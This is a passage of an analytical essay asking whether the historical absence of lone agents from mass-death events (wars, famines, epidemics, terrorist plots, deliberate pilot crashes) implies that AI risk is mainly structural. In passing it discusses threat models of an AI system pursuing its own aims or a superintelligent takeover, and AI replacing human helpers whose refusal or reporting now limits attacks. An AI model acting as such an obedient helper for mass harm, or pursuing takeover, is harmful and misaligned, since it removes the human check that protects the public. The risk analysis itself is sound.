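# Why no lone agent appears in the record of mass death, and what that says about AI risk

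## What does the record of mass death show, and how is it used as evidence about AI?

Almost all events that have killed millions of people were wars, famines, epidemics or forced labour. The worst massacres by individuals acting alone killed hundreds. If mass death means an event that kills at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time, the threshold today is about 8 million deaths, and nobody acting alone has come close to that.

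This gap matters for AI risk because people who worry about AI disagree about where a catastrophe would start. Some worry mostly about a single actor, such as a terrorist who builds a weapon with an AI system's help, or an AI system that pursues its own aims. Others worry mostly about races between companies and states, bad incentives, and institutions that stop working. Nobody can settle this by counting past AI catastrophes, since there haven't been any on this scale, so it is natural to look at other catastrophes. On one reading, history supports the worry about races and incentives, because structures have killed millions of people and individuals have not. On the rival reading, individuals never had the tools to kill on that scale, so their absence from the record is very weak evidence of what they would do with them.

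### Counting catastrophes

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. For example, an insurer estimating the chance that a particular house burns down this year can start from the share of similar houses that burned in past years. The insurer has to decide which houses count as similar, because the data alone don't determine this. The estimate will differ depending on whether the insurer uses all houses, wooden houses, or wooden houses with old wiring.

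In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the method to mass death. He combined five Wikipedia lists: major wars, slavery and other forced labour, famines, epidemics, and natural disasters. He divided each event's total deaths by the world population at its start. He left out technological disasters, which killed far fewer people, and genocides, because many coincided with wars and he would have counted the same deaths twice.

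He then defined a "catastrophe" as an event that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, however long it took, and a "strict catastrophe" as one that killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade. The time limit excludes the Mongol conquests from the strict category, because they killed roughly 9% of the world's population over two centuries.

| Type of event | At least 0.1% of humanity | At least 1%, within a decade | Deaths in the events of the middle column |
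|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | 33 | 4 | about 105 million |
| Famines | 28 | 8 | about 92 million |
| Epidemics | 15 | 5 | about 217 million |
| Forced labour | 6 | 0 | – |
| Natural disasters | 3 | 0 | – |
| Total | 85 | 17 | about 414 million |

The figures for the 17 strict catastrophes come from the list in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, and the death totals are sums over that list. (The list has four wars and five epidemics, but he gives them as five and four in the text.) The largest event is the Black Death, which killed 122 million people, or 27% of humanity. The plague of Justinian in the sixth century killed about 15%. Nothing else on the strict list reaches 5%, and World War II killed 3.1%.

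These numbers are rough. An older table in the same draft lists 91 million deaths for World War II, while the final table lists 70 million. Steinhardt also notes that the Taiping Rebellion appears twice among the 85, once as a war and once as a famine. Some events also fall very close to a threshold. For example, the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961, with about 29 million deaths in a world population of 2.97 billion, just misses the 1% threshold.

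Steinhardt calculates yearly rates from 1500 onward because the older record is thinner. He counts 51 catastrophes since then, which he gives as 0.11 per year (51 events in about 520 years is closer to 0.10), and 11 strict catastrophes, or 0.02 per year. An event that killed 0.1% of humanity has therefore happened about once a decade, and a fast one that killed 1% about twice a century.

How does the rate fall as events get worse? Among events that killed at least 1%, Steinhardt finds that frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed. Make the event ten times as deadly and it becomes ten times as rare. With r as a fraction, his figures amount to

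events per year ≈ 0.0002 / r

which gives 0.02 per year at 1% and 0.002 per year at 10%. Over 25 years that makes about a 5% chance (0.002 × 25) of an event that kills a tenth of humanity. A relation of this form is a power law, and its practical meaning is that extremes are much less rare than intuition suggests. Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* offers a good illustration: if human heights followed a power law, a teacher might well meet one eight-foot student in the course of a career.

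The formula fits less well at both ends. At 0.1%, it predicts 0.2 events per year, but Steinhardt observes only 0.08 fast ones. He suggests that a log-normal curve may fit better, or that smaller events go unreported. At 10%, the list has only two events in more than two thousand years, both before 1500, which is about half the rate the formula gives. The figure of 5% in 25 years therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on any count, and it could easily be off by a factor of two.

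It is also unclear whether the rate of catastrophes has stayed the same. Steinhardt ran two statistical tests on the period from 1500 to 1900, and neither could reject the hypothesis of a constant rate. He suspects that the cluster between 1850 and 1950 is partly an artefact of better reporting. Catastrophes became rarer after about 1950. Major wars fell from five in the first half of the twentieth century to one, the Korean War, in the second, and famines fell from nine to one. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives reason to be cautious about calling this progress. It found no particular trend in the gaps between very large wars. It also estimated that the true average toll of a war is considerably larger than the average of the wars on record, because under a power law the rare, very large wars cause most of the deaths, and a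 short sample will often miss them.

Deaths are similarly concentrated in Steinhardt's list, where four of the 17 events (the Black Death, World War II, the Spanish flu and the plague of Justinian) account for about two-thirds of the total. A single event of a type that has never happened could therefore still change which types account for most of the deaths.

### Lone agents and structural causes

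Steinhardt sorted his 85 events by type, not by who decided on them, so the claim that no lone agent appears among them needs a definition. Here, a lone agent is one decision-maker who can carry out an act without the willing cooperation of others. This includes a gunman who fires into a crowd but not a general, whose orders have no effect if his soldiers refuse to follow them.

Dictators are the hard case for the claim that no lone agent appears in the record. GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, groups the regimes of Stalin and Mao with the two world wars as the "big four" atrocities of the twentieth century. In both regimes one man made decisions that killed millions, but he needed officials to requisition grain, guards to run camps and clerks to keep lists. Many of them acted out of fear of people who were themselves afraid, but at some point this chain ends in a circle of supporters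 who could have refused and didn't. So a dictator is not a lone agent. If dictators did count, the record would contain lone agents and there would be no absence to explain.

Individuals can still matter. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a lot depends on the ideas and character of key people in pivotal historical moments. This is compatible with the definition, because a leader can tip a crisis into war and still depend on millions of others to fight it.

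A structural cause is an incentive, an institution or an interaction among many actors that can produce harm that no single actor intends. For example, two states that each arm because the other is arming can end up in a war that neither wanted. Many of the disasters on the list have structural causes, usually alongside other kinds. Hunger contributed to the unrest that started the Taiping Rebellion, and many of the deaths that followed came from drought, famine and disease. Many of the famines resulted from bad government policy, bad weather or both. In the European colonisation of the Americas, disease killed more people than war did. Steinhardt concludes from this mix of causes that anyone who wants fewer catastrophes should work on "more systemic upstream causes" as well as immediate ones.

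An event is not structural merely because no individual caused it. Epidemics and natural disasters make up 18 of the 85 events, and epidemics alone account for just over half of the deaths in the strict list. Structural conditions such as trade routes, crowding and hunger contributed to the epidemics, but so did the biology of the pathogens, which do not respond to incentives. The record shows most clearly that no lone agent caused any of these events. The claim that structures caused the deaths is true of a large part of the record but only partly true of the rest.

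### Accident, misuse and structure

The language of structure entered the AI debate mainly through a short article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, analysts usually divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is harm from people who use AI unethically, such as a campaign of faked videos or a drone rigged as a bomb. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, the system that failed or the person who abused it. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which examines how a technology changes the environment and the incentives in which everyone acts.

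One historical example is the railway before World War I. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a continental war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if the interpretation is right, the trains contributed to some 20 million deaths even though they ran as designed and nobody misused them. A parallel worry about AI concerns nuclear deterrence. If AI lets one state track another's missiles and submarines, the state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

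What looks like an ordinary accident can also have structural causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit at the time.

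Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a rough test, which is to ask how much the danger would have fallen if one agent had behaved differently, for example if the terrorist had a change of heart or the engineer took more care. If it would have fallen a lot, the agent is the right thing to look at, but if it would have stayed about the same because someone else would have done much the same thing, the right thing to look at is the structure. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

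Versions of the idea then spread. Several of the later schemes listed in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) keep a category for systemic or structural risks alongside misuse and malfunction. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) makes a similar distinction between a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an open takeover by a superintelligent system, and an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political institutions until they fail.

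Once lists of risks included "structural" as a heading, people began to ask how much of the total risk belonged under it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, argues that this question usually rests on a confusion, because structure was meant as a perspective one can take on any risk, not as a fixed class of events. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. A flood of machine-written misinformation involves misuse, but it also has structural causes if researchers released the model because publishing helped their careers. If every risk has a structural side, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk "is structural". One can still ask how much structural causes matter to a given risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The post does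 allow people to define a class of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as they say so and accept that the boundaries are blurry.

This clarification makes it harder to derive a percentage from the historical record, because wars and famines, like AI risks, aren't already classified as structural or not. Under the avalanche test, the claim that most AI risk is structural means that most of the chance of an AI catastrophe comes from situations in which changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the danger about as high as before. That is vague, but it could be true or false, so the dispute still has substance. The claim has this meaning from here on.

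### From the record to a claim about AI

Several authors come close to arguing for that claim from the history of mass death, but each either stops before reaching it or reaches a different conclusion.

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, states the conclusion most boldly in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). He thinks that "the large majority of AI x-risk is 'structural'", where x-risk (existential risk) means the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He argues by analogy with climate change and does not cite wars or famines. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argues, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves, and without regulation this leads to reckless deployment. He also warns that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control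 AI". A race between companies can produce a system that then acts on its own, so on his view structural pressures and a dangerous agent may both contribute to the same catastrophe.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales makes a longer case for taking structural danger seriously. He describes how disinformation, unemployment, cyberattacks and concentrated wealth could each weaken a society's ability to deal with the others, until together they cause a catastrophe. He argues from mechanisms rather than base rates and claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study.

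Steinhardt gives the base rates but draws a different lesson from them. He asks which properties AI shares with the historical drivers of catastrophe, and expects AI to add about ten percentage points to the 5% chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. He leaves open how much of that increase would come from structures and how much from agents.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge scholar of societal collapse, comes closest to arguing directly from history to AI. In an interview in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he blames nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups". This is a third reading of history, in which the culprits are organised groups acting deliberately rather than lone agents or a leaderless structure. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a collection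 of historical analogies for superintelligent AI, uses the past in the opposite way, treating cases in which a stronger party overran a weaker one as precedents for takeover by a single superior agent.

So no one appears to have made the full inference, and what follows is a reconstruction. It is still useful because people already cite both the record and the conclusion, and could easily connect them.

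1. No lone agent caused any of the events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity.
2. Structural causes produced most of those events.
3. Structures fill the record and lone agents are missing from it because structural processes are inherently more dangerous than agents.
4. AI will not change this.
5. Therefore, most catastrophic risk from AI is structural.

Premise 1 looks secure, given the definition of a lone agent. Premise 2 is weaker than it sounds because of the epidemics, though a defender could limit it to human-made disasters without weakening the argument much. The argument depends most on premise 3, the structural explanation of the record, because it connects what has happened to what is dangerous.

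The capability explanation denies premise 3. It holds that lone agents are missing from the record because they lacked the means, which include everything needed to carry out an act of a given size: knowledge, materials, labour, organisation and access. Someone who takes this view can accept that no individual ever killed millions, and even that structures usually did. Similarly, a town without cars has no car crashes, but that isn't evidence of how its residents would drive. The explanation also covers why armies and empires kill on a large scale. They do so partly because they bring together the labour, organisation and materials that one person lacks, so structures may appear dangerous largely because they have the means.

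If premise 3 fails, premise 4 has nothing to carry forward. A defender could instead argue from the base rate alone that most future catastrophes will have structural causes because most past ones did. But this treats AI catastrophes as further draws from the old reference class, which is reasonable only if whatever kept individuals out of that class continues to do so. If individuals were kept out because they lacked the means, and AI supplies some of those means, the old frequencies are a poor guide to the new ones.

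The capability explanation removes one reason for thinking that individuals wouldn't be dangerous if they had the means, but it does not show that they would be. The two explanations could both be partly right, since people might lack the means for mass death and also be very reluctant to use them. Steinhardt's list cannot distinguish these possibilities because it records what happened, not who could have caused it. The evidence that could distinguish them is how the few people with access to such means behaved.

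## Why have people acting alone killed hundreds at most?

The most people anyone has killed alone, in a well-documented case, is a little over two hundred. The table gives the highest death toll for each main method. It leaves out attackers who had accomplices, and the tolls do not include the killers.

| Means | Act | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | Shooting at a concert in Las Vegas, 2017 | 60 |
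| Firearms and a bomb | Attacks in Oslo and on the island of Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 75 |
| Explosives | Bomb on the quay at Bremerhaven, Germany, 1875 | 81–83 |
| Road vehicle | Truck driven into a crowd in Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
| Arson | Fire in the Daegu subway, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |
| Serial poisoning | Harold Shipman, an English doctor, 1975–1998 | at least 215 |
| Aircraft | EgyptAir Flight 990, 1999 | 216 |

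Some of these entries are disputed or uncertain. American investigators attributed the loss of Flight 990 to the first officer's actions at the controls, while Egypt blamed a mechanical fault. A public inquiry identified 215 of Shipman's victims and estimated that the true number was about 250. Excluding attacks that involved accomplices affects bombings the most. Timothy McVeigh's bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, but he had help preparing it. Al-Qaeda was behind the truck bombing that killed 213 people in Nairobi in 1998, and two men were in the truck.

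The present threshold for mass death is some 37,000 times the highest figure in the table.

### A search for a case above a thousand

If someone acting alone ever killed more than a thousand people, he probably did it by starting a fire in a city built of wood. Edo, now Tokyo, is a good place to look for such a case because it burned so often.

The Great Fire of Meireki destroyed most of Edo in 1657 and, together with a blizzard that followed it, killed around 100,000 people. According to legend, a priest started it by accident while burning a supposedly cursed kimono. Even if the legend were true, an accident would be little evidence of how many people one person can kill on purpose. One fire also doesn't account for the disaster. *明暦大火の出火・延焼経過*, a Japanese Cabinet Office study of how the fire began and spread, describes three large fires that broke out over two days, in a strong wind and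 after more than 80 days without rain.

SamuraiWiki's *Oshichi fire* repeats the popular story that a girl called Oshichi started the great fire of the winter of 1682–83 so that she could see her lover again. That fire killed between 830 and 3,500 people. In other accounts, the fire destroyed her house, she fell in love with a page at the temple where she took shelter, and a year later she attempted arson in the hope that another fire would bring them together. The authorities executed her for the later attempt, so in this version she killed nobody.

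The Great Meiwa Fire of 1772 may be an exception. Estimates of its death toll range from about 6,000 to 14,700, and the authorities burned a vagrant monk at the stake for setting it. His guilt is uncertain because the office that hunted arsonists often tortured suspects until they confessed. If he did set it, one man acting alone killed thousands, and "hundreds at most" is true only of the better-documented cases. The toll was still far below the threshold for mass death, 0.1% of humanity, which was roughly 800,000 people in 1772.

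He would also have had little control over the result. By one count, Edo had 1,798 fires between 1601 and 1867, and 49 great fires, or about one for every 37 fires. Arsonists could improve their odds by waiting for a windy day, but the fires were destructive mostly because dry wooden houses were packed close together. The shogunate slowly reduced this danger by clearing firebreaks and widening streets after 1657, and it began to require tiled roofs in the 1720s.

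So how many people one person can kill depends a great deal on the surroundings. Someone who can start a process that spreads by itself, such as a fire, needs very little strength of his own, and a city can limit the harm he can do by removing the fuel.

### Has one person's power to kill grown?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, proposes a "theorem" that a person working alone today can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He makes the argument in *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an essay he posted on The Technium in 2012 and later updated. He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill with various weapons, and they said several hundred. Old methods such as fire, poison and sinking a boat can kill hundreds, and he found that machine guns and drones give similar results.

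Kelly adds that he went through a very long list of rampage killers and that none of them killed more than 100 people. This is wrong if the list includes arson and deliberate plane crashes. The Daegu arsonist killed 192 people nine years before the essay appeared, and Flight 990 crashed earlier still. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner killed another 149. Such lists often put fires and plane crashes in a separate section from shootings, stabbings and vehicle attacks, which may be how he missed them. No lone attacker using guns, knives or road vehicles has killed 100 people, so his figure holds for what most people mean by a rampage. His broader claim, that nobody has killed more than hundreds, holds in every case except perhaps the fire of 1772.

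The theorem itself is harder to check because it is about power, and his evidence is death tolls, which also depend on what the killer wanted to do and on luck. The older record is also thin. A bomb in 1875 and a truck in 2016 killed about the same number of people, which fits the theorem for the industrial era, but there is no comparable list of attacks for the Roman Empire.

Everyone aboard Flight 990 and the Germanwings flight died, so the size of the plane limited the death toll in each case. Nothing suggests that the men at the controls were holding back. This fits the capability explanation better than the theory that lone people are not very dangerous. How often pilots, doctors and other insiders kill the people in their care is a separate question.

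### Deaths per participant

Kelly suspects that something similar is true of teams, and supports this by dividing deaths by participants. For the attacks of 11 September 2001, he counts 19 hijackers and a little over 3,000 deaths, and gives a ratio of at most 150. The usual count of 2,977 victims gives 157, slightly above his maximum, but the ratio would fall to about 30 if planners, financiers and others brought the number of participants to a hundred. For the atomic bombs, he compares 100,000 to 400,000 deaths with the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed. That is between 0.8 and 3.1 deaths per person, in line with his estimate of about one.

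The arithmetic is roughly right, but it is unclear how the number of deaths per participant relates to danger. By this measure, the Daegu arsonist, at 192, was far deadlier than the people who built the atomic bomb. The ratio is lowest for the largest of these events. If 8 million people took part in an event and each accounted for one death, the ratio would be a reassuring one death per participant, but the event would still be mass death. At the hijackers' ratio, killing 8 million people would take about 51,000 hijackers.

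The ratio also includes everyone who helped develop the weapon, though far fewer people are needed to use it. Most of the 130,000 people worked to make the first bombs possible. If the United States had dropped ten more, the number of deaths per participant would have risen with each one, because the workforce would have stayed about the same size. The ratio is low partly because the war ended, so it does not show that nuclear weapons need one participant for every victim.

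Another problem is that the ratio counts participants regardless of what they knew or could have stopped. Most workers on the Manhattan Project didn't know they were helping to make a bomb, so they had no occasion to refuse to help kill anyone. Kelly's larger argument depends less on how many people are involved than on how many understand the plan and can block it, a number that could be far smaller.

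### Why helpers might act as a brake

The most useful part of Kelly's essay is the argument that a more destructive project needs more people and so meets more resistance, which tends to limit the destruction. People are hard to kill in large numbers, and a plan to kill more of them at once is more complicated. It needs people to build the equipment, test it and keep it working. Kelly makes fun of the film villain whose secret lair runs perfectly with no staff, since things often break even with three computers and a network. Every extra helper has to be recruited, and most people don't want to take part in a massacre. Some will refuse, and some of those will tell somebody. Whoever provides the money may also ask what it is for.

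Kelly gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how strong the brake could be. Suppose that each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is then

0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of helpers. For 10 helpers it is 90%. It falls to 37% for 100 helpers and to 5% for 300. A plan that needed a thousand helpers would have almost no chance, even though each of them is 99% reliable.

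Real helpers are not independent, however. A sect recruits people who already share its beliefs, a government can imprison those who object, and a large project can keep most of its staff in ignorance. Each of these lowers the chance of exposure for the whole group, so the formula greatly overstates how much extra helpers hinder a plot. This is presumably why the organisations that killed the most people were also among the largest, whereas states would find it hardest to kill millions if more helpers always meant more effective resistance. Kelly acknowledges that whole countries do decide to kill, but he relies on Steven Pinker's view that wars are becoming less deadly, which the work by Cirillo and Taleb discussed earlier gives reason to doubt. His mechanism applies best to people who have to recruit volunteers in secret.

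Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, reach a similar conclusion by considering the motives of terrorists who want to destroy humanity or bring down civilisation. Among 8 billion people, they argue, it is almost certain that at least a handful want this, whether from despair, delusion or a private philosophy. But an individual would find it much harder to do than a group would, and a group usually needs its members to share the motive. Family loyalty or love of excitement can draw people into ordinary terrorism, but would be unlikely to persuade them to help end the world. That requires an ideology that recommends doing so, and such ideologies are rare.

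Three beliefs have been proposed as possible motives for mass killing. The first is that the corrupt world has to perish so that a better one can follow. The second, found in one form of environmentalism, is that humanity is a disease of the planet. The third is strong negative utilitarianism, which holds that reducing suffering is what matters and can seem to imply that ending all life would be a kindness. No known group has adopted the third as its programme.

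The claim that a handful of people want mass death is based on the size of the world's population, not on a count of such people. It is also hard to know how seriously to take someone who says he wants it. The Finnish environmental writer Pentti Linkola said that if there were a button that would kill millions of people, he would press it without hesitating, even if he had to sacrifice himself. He never had the chance, so nobody knows whether he would have done it. The filter itself is more convincing. A person acting alone can have any motive but has few means compared with a group, which can act only on a motive its members share.

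### Two groups that tried

RISE was a small group in Chicago, led by two college students, that planned to wipe out humanity with disease and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally enlightened survivors. It ended in January 1972, after some of its recruits went to the authorities. The police arrested both leaders, and nobody died. The case closely fits Kelly's mechanism, because the students couldn't carry out the plan without helpers, and some of those helpers turned against it.

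But RISE would probably have failed even without the informers, because its plan was far beyond what two students and a few friends could do.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, is a much better test because it had a lot of what RISE lacked. By common estimates it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and assets of between several hundred million and a billion dollars. Its members included university-trained scientists. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that the movement had to bring about the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a shorter article by Kallenborn and Ackerman, describes the aim as a cataclysmic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. After failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, the movement turned to violence.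 It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes.

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that the attack killed thirteen people and injured thousands. Eight years later, a man acting alone killed almost fifteen times as many people in the Daegu subway.

Refusal and leaks explain little of this. Aum held its members together with devotion and fear, and it murdered a follower who wanted to leave. In 1989 it also killed a lawyer who was working against it, his wife and their baby son. Its sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people in June 1994, and it was still free to attack Tokyo nine months later. Detection did play a part near the end, when the police were about to raid the movement's buildings and the leaders seem to have ordered the subway attack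 in a hurry to disrupt the raid. An attack with more preparation could have killed many more people, so the toll of thirteen doesn't show the most that such a group could do. Still, the movement had spent years and a lot of money on weapons, and its biological programme is not known to have killed anyone.

A likely reason is tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. A bread recipe gives the quantities and the oven temperature, but not how the dough should feel, and a beginner may ruin several loaves before learning that. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed American designers of nuclear weapons, argued in 1995 that even this work depends so much on personal judgement that the ability to do it could be partly lost if one generation failed to train the next. Someone with money can buy equipment and hire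 graduates, but can't quickly gain years of experience at a task that few people have ever done. Kallenborn and Ackerman think a future technology that demands this kind of experience poses a much lower risk of terrorist use.

Tacit knowledge is a particular problem for someone working alone, because he has to make all the mistakes himself, without the laboratory colleagues who have made different ones and could correct him. Kelly adds that a weapon needs repeated testing, and it is hard to see how one person could test something so lethal without killing himself or his family.

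This barrier can fall over time. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how better tools reduce the training needed for biological work. In one annual competition, teams of school and university students now produce work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could have done several years earlier. Kallenborn and Ackerman also report that experts disagree about how far this will go. Some think fears of engineered disease look overblown because technical obstacles remain, while others expect those obstacles to be overcome.

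They conclude that terrorists who wanted to destroy humanity have had far more ambition than capability, and that such terrorists are extremely unlikely to succeed in the near to medium term. A direct attack would require extraordinary resources. Terrorists with modest resources might instead sabotage an effort to prevent some other catastrophe, or commit a crude assassination that sets off a war between great powers, but these acts would destroy humanity only in rare circumstances. The assassin would resemble the arsonist in Edo, since most of the destructive force would come from something already there. But a war, unlike a fire, needs willing participants, so the assassin would not count as a lone agent.

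Recruits stopped RISE, which shows that Kelly's brake is real. Aum's organisation mostly obeyed, but Aum still couldn't do what it wanted, so the brake isn't the only obstacle. Two failed plots can't establish a rule, though, and the groups that fail may differ from one that succeeds.

### Is organisation just structure under another name?

A defender of the structural explanation could use much of this to argue that the capability explanation is the same explanation in different words. If organisation is among the means that lone agents lacked, then it takes an organisation to kill millions, and that sounds very much like saying that structures are more dangerous than agents.

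As Kelly remarks, people blame Mao or Hitler for deaths that required many helpers. One can say that a dictator lacked the means to kill so many until he had helpers, or that the deaths came from the system the helpers belonged to. Both statements are true, and they overlap so much as descriptions of what happened that we cannot decide between them by listing more atrocities.

The capability and structural explanations give organisation different roles. In the capability explanation, an organisation is a tool that lets someone do what he already wanted to do, while in the structural explanation it is a source of danger in its own right. The Great Chinese Famine involved both. Mao's government used its officials as a tool when it forced peasants into communes and took their grain. But local officials, who feared seeming disloyal and hoped for promotion, also reported harvests much larger than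 the real ones. The state then took grain that the villages needed to eat, which could happen without anyone wanting it.

To separate the two explanations, we can ask how the number of deaths would change if someone could replace the helpers with something that had the same skills, followed every order and never informed on anyone.

Whether obedient replacements for Mao's officials would have reduced the famine's death toll depends on what caused most of the deaths. Replacements with no careers to protect would have reported the true harvest, so fewer people would have died if false reports were the main cause. If the main cause was a policy that Mao would have pursued whatever the reports said, the replacements would have carried it out at least as thoroughly, and the toll would have been as high or higher. Replacing the helpers could therefore save lives if the structural explanation is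 right, but the capability explanation gives no reason to expect that.

The evidence suggests that we can't count on human helpers to save lives by refusing when a ruler intends the killing. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion ordered to shoot the Jews of the Polish town of Józefów in July 1942. The commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once, more dropped out during the day, and the others shot about 1,500 people. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the danger looks structural at the level of the individual policeman, because one man's refusal left it about as high as before. It looks less structural at the top, because the person giving the orders could have greatly reduced it by changing his mind.

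A dictator would therefore gain less from replaceable helpers than one might think, because he already has people who obey and can replace anyone who refuses. His main gain would be independence from the inner circle that could depose him, which would make him a lone agent for the first time. He might also attempt more. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it overwhelmingly likely that men like Hitler or Stalin would have tried to control the whole world if they had had the means and opportunity.

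The two explanations can describe the past in almost the same way, but they lead to different predictions, most of all about people who have no followers. In the calculation above, cutting the number of human helpers from 300 to 10 raises the chance of keeping the plan secret from 5% to 90%, without changing anyone's motives. If the capability explanation is right, some of the danger should then shift from governments to private individuals, including people who could never have recruited even ten others. If the structural explanation is right, such people would add little danger, and the next catastrophes would still come mostly from war, rivalry and bad policy.

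Kelly mentions the obvious candidate to replace human helpers, cheap superhuman AI, and expects society to use the same systems to stop the villains. If AI or anything else could do the helpers' work, it would remove the need to persuade others as well as the need for their labour. A group that wants to end the world has to find members who believe in doing so, and such beliefs are rare. Someone who needs no members could act on a grudge or a delusion that he had never managed to explain to anyone.

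## Do people who hold the means of mass death use them?

An airline pilot alone at the controls can kill hundreds of people without persuading anyone to help, because he already has the aircraft, the skill and the access. This makes pilots something close to a natural experiment, since their job gives them means that most people lack. If the capability explanation is right, some of the people who have means on this smaller scale should have used them, whereas if people acting alone are simply not very dangerous, hardly any should have, however many had the chance.

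Propensity is the chance per year that someone who holds the means of mass death uses them. It can be estimated by dividing the number of uses by the number of holder-years, which is the sum of the years each person held the means. As far as anyone knows, no private individual has ever been able to kill 8 million people, so most of the evidence comes from people who could kill far fewer. The exceptions are national leaders with nuclear weapons.

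### Pilots who crashed on purpose

Kenedi and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, searched medical databases, the web and the files of aviation-safety bodies for civilian cases up to April 2015. They excluded military missions and organised terrorism, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. They found 65 pilots who had killed only themselves and 18 cases of homicide-suicide, in which someone killed other people, or tried to, as well as himself. They counted 732 deaths in those 18 cases, though their case lists add up to 727.

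Pilots carried out 13 of the 18, and passengers carried out the other five by shooting or stabbing the crew or, in one case, apparently with a bomb. Most of the 13 pilots flew small or stolen aircraft and killed few people. Six were airline pilots with passengers on board, and their flights account for 572 of the deaths.

| Year | Flight | Deaths | Marked "probable" by Kenedi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
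| 1982 | Japan Air Lines, Tokyo Bay | 24 | no |
| 1994 | Royal Air Maroc, Atlas Mountains | 44 | yes |
| 1997 | SilkAir 185, Indonesia | 104 | yes |
| 1999 | EgyptAir 990, off the United States | 217 | yes |
| 2013 | LAM Mozambique, Namibia | 33 | no |
| 2015 | Germanwings 9524, France | 150 | no |

The totals include the pilot, except in 1982, when he survived. The "probable" cases are disputed or unresolved. For example, Indonesian investigators could not determine why the SilkAir plane crashed, while American investigators suggested that the captain had switched off both flight recorders and put the plane into a dive.

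The true number may well be higher. Kenedi and colleagues suspect that American investigators call a crash a suicide only when the proof is overwhelming, and many pilots leave no note. A British study they cite classed 0.72% of fatal crashes as definite suicides and about 2.4% as definite or probable. That study mostly concerned small private planes, whose crashes leave less evidence than airline crashes do.

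### Crashes since 2015

Two large crashes since then have raised the same suspicion, and in neither case has an official investigation found that a pilot acted deliberately.

China Eastern flight 5735 dived into a hillside in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released data from the plane's flight recorder. According to AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off ahead of deadly* (2026), the fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" at the same moment while the plane was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them. The data recorder lost power during the descent, but the voice recorder had a battery and probably kept recording. Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch*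 (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities have not published what it captured. They lead the investigation and have issued no final report, and the NTSB leaves it to them to determine the cause.

The other crash is Air India flight 171, which came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad in June 2025 and killed 260 people. According to the preliminary findings, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), both fuel switches moved to "cutoff" one second apart, about three seconds after the plane left the ground. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. Someone then moved both switches back, but the plane was too low for the engines to recover. Investigators did not establish why the switches had moved.

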